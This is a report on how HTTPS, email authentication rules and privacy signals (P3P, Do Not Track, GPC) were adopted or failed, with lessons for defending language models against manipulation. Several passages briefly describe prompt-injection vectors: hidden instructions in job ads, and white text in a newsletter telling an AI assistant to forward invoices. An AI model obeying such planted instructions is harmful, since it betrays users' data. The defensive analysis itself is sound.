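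Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, report that Chrome's HTTPS share climbed from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has barely moved since. ISRG's figures from Firefox are lower, at about 80% worldwide, and ISRG says it knows little about the unencrypted remainder. Part of that remainder comes from private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. No authority can issue an ordinary certificate for a private address, because the same address exists on many networks. Excluding private addresses raises Chrome's share on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%.

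Chrome's newest measure asks all users for permission before connecting to a public site over unencrypted HTTP, as *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced on October 21. The old label appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data, and it never appeared for an HTTP address that redirected at once to an encrypted page. Chrome doesn't ask again about a site unless the user has stayed away for at least two weeks, according to *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026). Nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week. According to Google, no other browser had turned this protection on for everyone by default. Users can still switch it off or continue to the site, so HTTP has not disappeared.

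### How people respond to warnings

The best-known studies concern a different warning, the full-page one that appears when a site's certificate is invalid. Mirian and colleagues describe a comparison by Akhawe and others, which found that users clicked through Firefox's warning far less often than Chrome's. Felt and others later redesigned Chrome's warning, which then stopped 30% more users from continuing. So a warning's design can change behaviour considerably, at least when the warning blocks the page.

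Subtler signals work less well. DeBlasio and colleagues cite research showing that users can overlook labels such as "Not secure". Browsers once displayed special marks for certificates whose owners had passed stricter identity checks, but Aas and colleagues report that users neither noticed nor understood the difference. Some people may also mistake a reassuring mark for approval of the site's content. Browser makers therefore shifted from marking HTTPS as secure to warning about HTTP.

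If users often miss the "Not secure" label, it probably affected website operators most. A shop owner can't easily tell how many customers notice it next to the shop's name, and switching to HTTPS costs less than finding out. The figures for Chrome's new permission request don't show how well it protects people either, because they measure how often the request appears, not how many users turn back.

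### Policing the certificate authorities

More certificates do not help if the authorities that issue them are careless. In 2011, attackers obtained certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, for domains they didn't own. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) recounts that such certificates made it possible to intercept connections to services like Gmail. *Mission Accomplished?* (Gasser, Scheitle and colleagues, 2017) traces several later safeguards, including Certificate Transparency, to failures of this kind. Certificate Transparency records newly issued certificates in public logs, where a domain's owner can look for any they never requested.

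The common rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of certificate authorities and the makers of browsers and operating systems. The browser makers enforce the rules, because an authority's certificates are nearly useless once the main browsers reject them. Browsers stopped trusting Symantec, formerly one of the largest authorities, after a dispute over certificates it had issued improperly. In data from Aas and colleagues, the number of tracked sites using its Symantec, GeoTrust and Thawte brands fell from about 17,200 in January 2018 to 561 a year later. Many of these sites probably moved to DigiCert, which had bought Symantec's certificate business.

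In October 2026, for example, a researcher found that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had generated eight signing keys with so little randomness that an outsider could easily have worked them out and impersonated any website. To prove the keys could be worked out, the researcher signed a short message with all eight. According to Mozilla's timeline in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (Jackson, 2026), the report arrived at 20:06 UTC on October 17, and Firefox had blocked the affected certificates by 22:59, without users having to install an update. Chrome blocked them the same day. Apple followed on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20 (*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, 2026).

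Browser makers and members of the public then asked eMudhra how it managed its other keys. It announced that it would leave the global certificate business, but the Chrome Root Program (2026), in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, found its answers unconvincing. Chrome's managers decided to reject certificates under eMudhra's remaining root if their earliest timestamp from a public log fell after November 16. Older certificates would continue to work, so existing sites would not have to replace theirs overnight. Using log timestamps makes the cut-off harder to evade, because an authority could write a false date on a new certificate but could not so easily obtain an old timestamp.

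Acting this quickly depends on having a narrow question and evidence that every browser maker can check. It is much easier to establish whether someone else holds a private key than whether a web page is meant to mislead a language model.

### Standards without a gatekeeper

The operators of the internet's root directory signed it with DNSSEC in 2010. A companion standard called DANE followed in 2012 and would have let website operators vouch for their own keys through DNSSEC. But DANE was useful to websites only if browsers supported it, and browser makers saw little reason to support a standard that no websites used. By 2019, Aas and colleagues found essentially no servers using DANE and no major browser that supported it. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by issuing certificates that browsers already supported.

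When Google announced its ranking signal, the Internet Society (2014) asked what would happen if signing a domain with DNSSEC also counted. A higher ranking would have given operators an immediate reason to sign their domains, and most .com domains are still unsigned.

Routing has a similar difficulty. Networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert traffic. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the record. The system helps little unless address holders publish records and other networks check them. According to a newsletter from TinyFish, tens of thousands of networks have to decide separately whether to take part, with no equivalent of a browser through which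 all the traffic passes.

RPKI has made more progress than this contrast may suggest. By May 2024, signed records covered more than half of the routes for IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, according to a US National Institute of Standards and Technology monitor. Standards can therefore spread without a dominant gatekeeper. RPKI has taken longer to spread than HTTPS, though, and the figure measures published records, not how many networks reject false announcements.

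### Did it take one company's market power?

Chrome had about 54% of the browser market while the warnings spread, according to TinyFish. Google also ran the dominant search engine, so it could reward sites for adopting HTTPS and penalise them for refusing. It had commercial reasons to do both. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, pointed out that people who feel safe online spend more time with the advertisements and services that earn Google money. On this view, the spread of HTTPS shows only that a company with enough power can get what it wants.

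HTTPS was already spreading before Chrome and Firefox introduced their password warnings, so those warnings cannot explain all of its growth. Felt and colleagues found that the HTTPS share of desktop browsing rose by more than ten percentage points in 2016, before either browser's warnings. The number of top websites using HTTPS by default doubled between early 2016 and early 2017. Google's ranking signal and announced plans may have contributed, but so did public anger over surveillance and free certificates from a nonprofit that Google had not helped to found. Mozilla also imposed warnings, so website operators could not avoid them by telling visitors to use Firefox.

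Google's power seems to have mattered most for website operators who still saw no reason to switch to HTTPS. It worked partly because complying had become so cheap. If a browser had put a full-page warning on every HTTP site in 2006, its users would have seen it almost everywhere and might well have changed browsers.

This power also lets one company set the timetable for everyone else. On December 3, 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave website operators until March 15, 2027, to replace any certificate that depends on an authority's P-256 key, a common type. After that date, Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors of sites that still use such a certificate. Google presents the change as part of a faster move to cryptography that can resist quantum computers. The deadline may be prudent, but it gives operators about a hundred days and little choice.

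The companies behind the most popular AI search systems and agents could gain similar influence over websites, since they decide which pages their models read and recommend. They could reward sites for following a technical standard if software can check compliance as simply as it checks for HTTPS, but software can't check a site's honesty that simply.

### An authentic page can still deceive

HTTPS prevents one way of manipulating language models. Someone who controls a wireless network could otherwise insert instructions into a page on its way to an agent, but HTTPS ensures that the agent receives the page exactly as the site sent it.

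A certificate shows which domain a page came from, but a fraudster may own that domain. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that, by some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS in 2019, many with certificates from Let's Encrypt. Some critics wanted certificate authorities to refuse such sites. Let's Encrypt checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites for a time, then stopped. An authority sees a site only when it issues a certificate, and the content can change a minute later. It can also act only against a whole domain, so it would have to cut off a major news site over one infected advertisement.

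HTTPS doesn't stop hidden instructions in a job advertisement either. The platform's certificate is valid, and the instructions reach the model intact.

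## How large mailbox providers made senders authenticate email

Mail servers still pass messages to one another using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982 and lets a sender claim any address. Engineers later added three ways to detect forgeries, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but for years many domain owners ignored them or chose settings that blocked nothing. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began to penalise large senders that did not authenticate their mail. Adoption then rose sharply, although protection against forgery rose much less.

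### From sender to inbox

Suppose a seed shop emails its newsletter to a customer who uses Gmail. As Hu, Peng and Wang (2017) explain in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, the message carries two sender addresses. The shop's server gives one, the Return-Path, when it connects to Gmail's server, and the customer sees the other in the "From" line. SMTP, the protocol for sending email, checks neither, so anyone can send a message with the shop's address in the From line. Hu and colleagues sent themselves an email that appeared to come from the US immigration service, and Yahoo delivered it to the inbox without a warning.

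SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a shop publish a list in the domain name system of the servers that may send its mail. Gmail can then check whether the server delivering a message is on the list. But Gmail looks up the list for the domain in the Return-Path, so a forger can put their own domain there, pass the check, and still show customers the shop's address.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the shop's server signs each message with a private key, and Gmail checks the signature using the matching public key from the shop's domain records. A valid signature means that nobody has altered the signed parts of the message on the way. The forger can pass this check too, by signing with a key that belongs to their own domain.

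DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires SPF or DKIM to pass for a domain that matches the one in the From line, a condition called alignment. A message with a forged From line fails if it passes those checks only for the forger's own domain. The domain owner also publishes a policy that asks receivers to refuse failing messages (p=reject), put them in the spam folder (p=quarantine) or take no particular action (p=none). The current standard, Herr's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (2026), treats this policy as the owner's preference, so receivers such as Gmail still make the final decision.

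### Why voluntary adoption stalled

In 2015, about 40% of the million most popular domains had SPF and only 1% had DMARC. Hu and colleagues asked 4,000 email administrators why, and nine agreed to answer. Of the eight whose systems the researchers could examine, seven ran all three checks on incoming mail, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records for their own domains. One administrator said he had no motive to set up SPF himself but wanted everyone who wrote to his customers to do so. Nine people are too few to represent the industry, but their answers fit the problem of externalities, since a domain's records mostly protect other companies' users.

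The administrators also feared losing legitimate mail. Departments at a large university, for example, may buy newsletter tools without telling the central IT staff. If the university publishes a strict policy before it has found all these tools, receivers may reject its newsletters.

Even domains that adopted SPF often got little protection from it. Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2025), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, checked 12.8 million domains in 2023 and found SPF records on 56.5% of them. But 34.7% of the domains allowed more than 100,000 internet addresses to send their mail, so a forger with access to any one of those addresses would pass the check. The researchers emailed 111,951 operators about faulty records. Two weeks later, the operators had corrected 3.3% of the entries. More corrections may have followed, but telling operators about the problem seems not to have been enough to get most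 of them to fix it quickly.

### A government order with two deadlines

The US Department of Homeland Security had more success with federal agencies. In October 2017 it issued a binding directive, CISA's *BOD 18-01*, that gave them 90 days to publish a DMARC policy of at least p=none and a year to reach p=reject. Between the two deadlines, agencies could use DMARC reports to find legitimate senders they had forgotten.

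Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) reports that by the day before the final deadline, the share of federal domains with DMARC had risen from about 18% to 85%, and 74% had reached p=reject. The true compliance rate may have been higher, because the count included defence and intelligence domains that the directive partly exempted. Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018) cites a lower count by the security company Valimail, which put compliance at just over 50%, up from 4%. The two companies evidently counted differently, but both found a large rise within a year.

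They also agree that compliance was hard for domains that actively send email, which made up about 90% of those Fortra listed as out of compliance. The owner of a domain that sends no email can tell receivers to reject everything from it without losing a real message.

Mellafe (2026), in *The Coverage Gap*, says a binding mandate for a defined group is the strongest observed predictor of rapid adoption. He contrasts the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark, which all have some form of government email rule, with Chile, where he finds faulty email authentication at 84% of operators of vital services. These countries differ in many other ways, so the rapid change inside the US government is better evidence. However, a government can impose requirements on its own agencies far more easily than on a foreign retailer.

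### The bulk-sender rules

Mailbox providers can influence a shop that sends newsletters, because the shop wants them to arrive. In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses. The number of unauthenticated messages that users received then fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. On October 3, 2023, Google and Yahoo jointly announced stricter rules for bulk senders, to take effect on February 1, 2024. Slavin, in *Google & Yahoo’s Bulk Sender Mandate*, describes this as the first time that two of the largest providers had coordinated such requirements.

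Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Mail from subdomains counts towards the total, and a domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Yahoo sets no fixed threshold. According to Mailgun, Yahoo product director Marcel Becker says that anyone who regularly sends mass mail should consider themselves a bulk sender.

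Bulk senders must pass both SPF and DKIM, with at least one of them aligned to the From line, and must publish a DMARC record. They must also let people leave a marketing list with one click. Google wants the share of messages that users report as spam to stay below 0.1% and never reach 0.3%. Smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM.

Google introduced the penalties slowly. According to TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*, it first returned temporary errors for a small portion of the offending messages, so that senders could find and fix the cause, and gradually started rejecting them from April 2024. Senders that already had an unsubscribe link had until June to add the one-click version. In November 2025 Google stepped up both temporary and permanent rejections. Satish M (2026), in *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026*, notes that the rules themselves have not changed since 2024.

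Microsoft followed on May 5, 2025, with similar authentication rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail. According to its *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders*, Microsoft had planned to send non-compliant mail to the junk folder first and reject it at a later date. But BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported rejections from the first day. Senders had reason to be confused, because Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes the junk folder as the first step.

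### More records, less protection

Google credits the rules with a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays these figures and adds that 2.5 million domains newly adopted some form of authentication in the first 60 days of that year. Valimail sells DMARC services and Google is assessing its own policy, but the change is too large to dismiss. If both of Google's numbers use the same baseline, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still reached Gmail users. Google did not say how much fraud the rules prevented.

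Independent researchers and DMARC vendors have since examined what domain owners published. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* describes Berezin's daily scans of the million most popular domains. Eagle Country's *New Report DMARC Adoption Surges but Most Domains Still Don't Enforce Protection* reports a survey by the vendor EasyDMARC, and DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers a larger set of domains. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) covers a small group of organisations in that industry. In the table, "enforce" means p=quarantine or p=reject, and some percentages are calculated from the published counts.

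| Survey | Domains or organisations | Publish DMARC | Enforce it | Enforcing share of publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berezin, July 2026 | 1 million | 46% | 22% | 47% |
| EasyDMARC, in Eagle Country, early 2026 | 1.8 million | 52% | 23% | 44% |
| DMARCguard, February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30% | 13% | 42% |
| *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, March 2026 | 129 | 71% | 40% | 56% |

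EasyDMARC counted 523,921 valid DMARC records in 2023 and 937,931 in early 2026, but many domains that publish a record don't ask for enforcement. The most common record in Berezin's data, published by 58,064 domains, contains only the version number and p=none, which requests no action against mail that fails the check. It has no address for reports, so the domain owner doesn't receive any. The enforcing share in Berezin's data fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before his July count.

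The large mailbox providers require bulk senders to authenticate their own mail, but a sender can meet the DMARC requirement with a policy of p=none, which doesn't ask receivers to block forgeries. Gmail may still block them because it uses a failed DMARC check as one signal among several, but a smaller provider that only follows the published policy will let them through.

Asked why it accepted p=none, Microsoft replied that it wanted to tighten its requirements over time without major disruption. Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* gives no date for this. Demanding p=reject immediately would have blocked a lot of legitimate mail, but the US directive had dealt with the same risk by setting a second deadline. Without a second deadline, many domain owners had no reason to move beyond p=none once they had published a record.

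### Sharing data about abuse

Google timed the release of its figures for a gathering of M3AAWG, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group. Mailbox providers, bulk senders and security companies use this industry body to share data on abuse and develop recommended practices. Providers and senders need information from each other. Google can see thousands of messages that fail authentication in the seed shop's name, but only the shop knows whether they come from a forger or from a newsletter service it forgot to authorise.

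Providers that take part in DMARC reporting normally send domain owners a daily summary of mail that used their name and whether it passed authentication. These reports help owners detect forgeries because, as CISA points out, a forger is unlikely to send the owner a copy. Google also gives senders data on delivery errors and spam reports through Postmaster Tools, so they can notice a problem before Gmail starts refusing their mail.

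M3AAWG can't make outsiders follow its advice, and many senders never hear about such changes. In a Mailgun survey, 36.9% of senders did not know about the 2024 rules. An industry body can help the parties work out what to require and see whether the requirements are working, but only the providers, through their control over delivery, could make senders comply.

### Forwarding, small senders and concentrated power

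Authentication can fail for legitimate messages that are forwarded or sent through a mailing list. If the seed shop's customer has an old university address that forwards to Gmail, the newsletter arrives from the university's server, which is not on the shop's SPF list. The DKIM signature can survive forwarding, but a mailing list often adds a footer to each message, which breaks the signature as well. DMARC then fails, and under p=reject the message may not be delivered.

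Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from its alignment rule. Microsoft recommends Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which lets forwarders pass on the results of checks they made before changing a message. *Forward Pass* (2023), a study of attacks that use forwarding, shows that neither remedy is complete, because forgers can exploit leniency towards forwarded mail and ARC works only if forwarders adopt it too. A comprehensive fix would require redesigning the whole set of email security protocols.

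After Microsoft's change, one user complained in the comments on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* that a ticket seller's verification email had never arrived. The user had bought the tickets with an address on a personal domain that forwarded mail to an Outlook.com account. The user could only guess at the cause, and a few complaints don't show how common such losses are. But recipients who want a sender's mail can't override Microsoft's rule by adding the sender to their safe list.

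Most small senders fall below the 5,000-message threshold and avoid the full set of rules, but they can still have trouble getting mail accepted. A reader of Berezin's article who runs mail servers for family members wrote that Gmail usually marked their messages as spam, and that a stricter DMARC policy might make things worse. Many others have stopped running their own servers. Among popular domains that receive mail, the share that do so themselves fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Google and Microsoft now receive mail for 38.6% of these domains. The bulk-sender rules can't be the main cause of this shift, because it began well before 2024 and the rules don't apply to Google's business accounts.

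Concentration also made the rules effective, because few businesses are willing to lose every customer with a Gmail address, but it leaves senders little power to negotiate. Google and Yahoo gave them four months' notice and then started with temporary errors, whereas Microsoft announced its rules only in April 2025, about a month before enforcement. In the comments, one sender called this timeframe "absurdly short". Microsoft had exempted business accounts because their complicated mail systems could break DMARC, and the sender pointed out that companies sending mail have complicated systems too.

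### Why authenticated spam is still spam

A spammer can register a domain, publish valid SPF, DKIM and DMARC records, and send spam that passes every check. DMARC stops the spammer from using the seed shop's exact domain, but not from buying a similar one. *A Maginot Line in Cyberspace*, a 2017 critique of the US directive, argued more broadly that attackers routinely get past DMARC's protection.

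Attackers can easily get new domains. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined about 1.52 million malicious domains from the first five months of 2026. Attackers had created roughly 89% of them for malicious use, and mostly used them within weeks. On some days, a single registrar sold thousands of them. The remaining domains belonged to legitimate owners whose sites attackers had compromised. An attacker who controls such an owner's mail system can send messages that pass authentication and benefit from the owner's reputation.

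Mailbox providers therefore need a record of how each sender behaves, and that record is only reliable if email is authenticated. Without authentication, a forger could ruin the seed shop's reputation by sending spam in its name, or use the shop's good reputation to get spam delivered. Sendmarc's *Google DMARC requirements* quotes Neil Kumaran, a product manager at Google, as saying that Google can classify messages better once authentication gives it confidence in their source. Providers use limits on spam reports to judge senders' behavior. If 10,000 people receive the shop's newsletter and 30 report it as spam, the shop reaches the 0.3% limit even if all its email is authenticated. A bulk sender above the limit can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days.

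A spammer can escape a bad reputation by abandoning a domain when complaints build up, and if providers respond by distrusting all new domains, honest newcomers suffer. Reputation also depends on recipients recognising abuse. People can report an unwanted advertisement, but they may never notice white text in a newsletter that tells their AI assistant to forward their invoices. The message passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and no one reports the sender. A reputation system to counter LLM manipulation would therefore need evidence from AI developers or automated scanners as well as users' complaints. Signed requests let a website check who runs a visiting agent, but the website likewise needs a separate record of how that agent behaves.

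## Why the P3P and Do Not Track signals failed

Some proposed defences against LLM manipulation need one party to declare something in machine-readable form and others to act on it. Franklin and colleagues' proposed labels for content that websites intend for AI systems would work this way, as does robots.txt, a file in which websites list pages that crawlers should avoid. Two older privacy standards took the same approach, and both failed. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let websites describe their privacy practices to browsers, and Do Not Track let people tell websites that they didn't want to be tracked. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, worked on both for years.

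### How P3P rewarded false declarations

Hardly anyone reads privacy policies. Cranor (2013), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, cites an estimate that reading the policy of every site a person visits, once a year, would take 244 hours. P3P, which W3C published in 2002, would have let the browser read the policies instead. A site could publish a full policy in a standard format, along with a compact policy about its cookies, the small pieces of data that a site stores in a browser and can use to recognise a returning visitor. The compact policy was a string of short codes, such as TEL, which meant that the site might use the data for telemarketing.

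Microsoft's Internet Explorer used compact policies to decide which cookies to accept. By default, it rejected a cookie from a third party, such as an advertiser on a news page, if that company sent no compact policy or disclosed that it collected identifiable information without giving people a choice. But the browser only looked for combinations of codes on a list of unacceptable ones. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and never checked whether a policy was complete. An advertiser whose cookie would be rejected if it described its tracking honestly could therefore get the cookie accepted by sending gibberish. Amazon's entire compact policy was the made-up code "AMZN", and in 2009 Facebook's was "HONK".

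In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) used software to check compact policies from 33,139 websites for invalid codes, missing codes and contradictions. They found errors in 11,176 policies, or 34%. Internet Explorer would have accepted the cookies that came with 98% of the faulty policies. Most of the sample came from the records of a privacy search engine, so it may not represent the whole web. One hosting service, Tripod, accounted for 23% of the faulty policies, and counting each domain only once lowers the error rate to 24%.

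Some of the errors were probably typing mistakes, but many sites had evidently copied a policy to keep their cookies from being blocked. One invalid string, "CAO PSA OUR", appeared 2,756 times. Microsoft's support site had recommended it as a workaround for a problem in Internet Explorer, which could misidentify a site's own content as third-party.

Another 4,360 sites used a string advertised in a blog post as a way to get cookies past any privacy setting. The string was formally valid, so the 34% doesn't include these sites. When Leon and colleagues examined 30 of them by hand, they found no ordinary privacy policy on 15, and none of the policies on the other 15 properly matched the codes. Internet Explorer could have caught "AMZN" by rejecting malformed policies, but it could not detect a false policy that was well formed.

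Websites also risked little by publishing false P3P policies. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, and Leon and colleagues thought that the US Federal Trade Commission had the authority to act against false ones. But as of June 2012, Cranor knew of no public enforcement action over P3P. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, didn't routinely check compact policies. A court initially dismissed a private lawsuit over Amazon's policy, largely because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged any harm, but a judge later let one claim proceed.

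In 2012 Microsoft accused Google of bypassing Internet Explorer's privacy settings in a similar way. Whetstone replied for Google in *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting* that complying was impractical because Internet Explorer's rules broke newer features, such as signing in to other websites with a Google account. She also pointed out that Microsoft's own msn.com and live.com sent invalid policies. P3P was out of date by then. W3C had closed the working group in 2006 for lack of industry participation, and Firefox, Safari and Chrome never supported the standard. This explains why companies wanted to bypass the check, but people who relied on Internet Explorer's settings still received cookies that the browser should have blocked.

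### The dispute over tracking

With Do Not Track, the declaration went from the browser to the website instead. A browser with the setting turned on added "DNT: 1" to every request. Firefox and Internet Explorer introduced the setting in 2011, and W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) reports that all the major browsers eventually supported it. Sending the signal was easy, but a W3C working group that began in 2011 had great difficulty agreeing on what websites should do when they received it.

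*Do Not Track Does Not Conquer* (Willis, 2012) describes how two advertising industry groups interpreted the Do Not Track signal in their own way: companies would continue to collect data but stop using it to target advertisements. If someone visited a newspaper's website and then a shoe shop's, an advertising network that served both could still record the visits, as long as it didn't then show that person advertisements for shoes. The Direct Marketing Association went further and proposed an exception for "marketing", which would have allowed the practice that most people wanted to stop.

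W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across multiple distinct contexts, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context where the activity occurred. A context is a set of sites or other resources under the same control. The newspaper could therefore study what readers did on its own pages, but the advertising network couldn't combine a reader's visits to the newspaper and the shop.

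W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) allowed exceptions for limiting how often a person saw an advertisement, for billing, for security and for fixing errors. The Digital Advertising Alliance, one of the groups with its own interpretation of Do Not Track, had left W3C's working group long before W3C published these final texts. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that the working group's co-chair, Peter Swire, left at around the same time and doubted that the group could succeed.

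### Microsoft's default and the lack of any duty

Microsoft announced in 2012 that Internet Explorer 10 would turn on Do Not Track by default. Advertisers and even some of the standard's supporters objected. Mozilla had long argued that the signal should express the user's choice, not the browser maker's. Roy Fielding, an editor of the standard, changed the Apache web server software to ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. According to The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* (2012), about 60% of websites used Apache.

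By then Microsoft had revised its plan so that people would see the Do Not Track option during installation, already selected. MediaPost's *Can Apache's Do-Not-Track Killer Survive?* reports that many observers thought the new version complied with W3C's standards. But W3C eventually required general-purpose browsers to leave the setting off until a user chose otherwise, reasoning that websites would respect the signal only if they believed people had deliberately turned it on.

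This argument makes sense only if websites are free to ignore the signal. Few people change their default settings, so a signal that is off by default costs advertisers little but protects few people. One that is on by default could cost advertisers much of their income from targeting, which gives them a strong reason to refuse. The spread of HTTPS made it easier for browsers to demand encryption from the remaining sites, whereas each additional user of Do Not Track made cooperation more expensive for advertisers.

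The Do Not Track standard did not oblige recipients of the signal to obey it. W3C wrote that the standard did not define what a recipient had to do to comply with a user's preference, apart from how to communicate compliance. The companion document set rules only for companies that chose to claim they followed them. Under the protocol, a server could reply with the code "D" to indicate that it was disregarding the signal. Twitter said it would honour Do Not Track, while the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said its site would ignore it.

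Jia (2019) announced on January 17, 2019, that W3C had closed the group because adoption had not proceeded. Apple removed the Do Not Track setting from Safari the following month. The University of Oxford (2020) adds that the setting could even help trackers, who can combine it with other browser settings to recognise a particular person.

### How California made a similar signal binding

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. A browser sends each site a one-bit signal that means the site must not sell the user's personal data, share it with third parties or use it to target advertising in another context (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining GPC*). The main difference is that California law requires businesses to obey GPC.

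The rule is in section 7025 of the state's privacy regulations, which the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) would amend. A business that sells or shares personal information must treat a valid signal as a legal request to opt out, and can't demand extra information first. If a visitor is logged in to a shop's site, the opt-out applies to her account as well as her browser. The opt-out also overrides an account setting that allows sharing, although the shop may ask her to consent again. The shop can still use records of her purchases for its own business.

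On December 4, 2026, California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2026), began a formal process to name GPC in its regulations and require businesses to honour opt-out signals before they deploy tracking technologies used to sell or share data. According to Cookie Gate's *GPC Signal Handling*, a separate California law will require browser makers to offer an opt-out signal from January 1, 2027. Gilbert (2026), in *What to expect when you’re expecting the Global Privacy Control*, reports that more than half of the 23 US states with comprehensive privacy laws require or recommend that businesses respect such signals.

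### Enforcement and compliance

The state attorney general and CalPrivacy enforce the California law. In the attorney general's largest recent case, Disney agreed to a $2.75 million settlement (Cooley, 2026). Disney accepted GPC signals, but according to Mondaq, people who opted out could still have their data sold or shared on other devices or through third-party trackers. Earlier settlements over opt-outs involved Sephora, DoorDash, Sling TV and Healthline.

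CalPrivacy fined PlayOn Sports, a youth sports media company, $1.10 million in March 2026 for not providing an effective opt-out, according to White & Case's *California Privacy Protection Agency issues $1.10 million fine* (2026). Digital Compliance Bureau's *California Opt-Out Fines* reports later settlements of $1.55 million with Hertz and $218,000 with the clothing company Filson. Paul Weiss (2026) puts California's privacy penalties for the first quarter of 2026 at more than $4.22 million. Disney and PlayOn account for about nine tenths of that, so regulators had punished only a few companies. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut had also tried to reach more businesses at once by announcing a joint investigation of those that failed to honour GPC (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2025).

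Measurements suggest that compliance is still patchy. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) examined a code that websites use to tell advertising companies whether a visitor has opted out. Some sites reported no opt-out even when the researchers' browser was sending the Global Privacy Control signal, which violates California law according to the study. But by November 2023, the privacy policies of 1,350 sites in its data mentioned opt-out signals, and many had recently added the term "Global Privacy Control".

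Rijo cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites, which found that Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. This is a poor result for the largest advertising company, but it doesn't mean that 86% of websites broke the law. The law also doesn't cover every site. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) limited one of its tests to US companies with revenue above $25 million to be reasonably sure that the law applied.

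*Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) found only 64 bank websites that respected Global Privacy Control, while 1,454 banks, or 70.1%, allowed third-party cookies. These figures don't show how many banks broke the law, because a third-party cookie doesn't prove that a bank sold anyone's data, and California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers.

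### Which difference mattered

| Signal | Who sends it | Defined meaning | Legal duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | Website | Yes, a fixed set of codes | Not to deceive, if a site published a policy | No public action by mid-2012 |
| Do Not Track | User | Disputed for years | None | None |
| GPC | User | Yes, an opt-out from sale and sharing | Yes, for businesses that the law covers | California's attorney general and CalPrivacy |

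A defined meaning was not enough by itself, since P3P had one from the start and still failed. P3P policies arguably had legal force as well, which suggests that active enforcement makes a large difference. The effect of each feature is hard to isolate, because GPC combines a defined meaning, legal force and active enforcement, and no state has tried them one at a time.

GPC also requires less trust than P3P did. The signal states a user's preference, which the user has no reason to misrepresent. Investigators can check whether a business complies by visiting its site with the signal on and watching where the data goes, although they can't see everything that happens on the company's servers. A P3P policy was a website's claim about its own conduct, which the browser couldn't verify. A label for AI content would have the same weakness, and an agent that relied on one would be making the mistake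 Internet Explorer made when it trusted P3P policies.

### Was it really about advertising revenue?

Perhaps no signal could have succeeded while so many websites depended on targeted advertising. The University of Oxford warns against simply blaming advertisers for the failure of Do Not Track, because news outlets and other publishers needed the revenue. Tene and Polonetsky (2012) argued that the quarrels over details hid a deeper disagreement about whether tracking was good for society. In Ozment and Schechter's model, businesses that such a standard leaves worse off would not adopt it, however many others did.

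Customers might have changed sites' incentives by favoring those with better privacy. Cranor describes an experiment in which 89 people used a search engine to buy products with their own credit cards. Most chose the cheapest shops when the results had no privacy ratings, but a significant number paid more to buy from shops with better privacy policies when the ratings appeared. However, this was a laboratory study with accurate ratings, and sites' false P3P declarations would have made such ratings unreliable.

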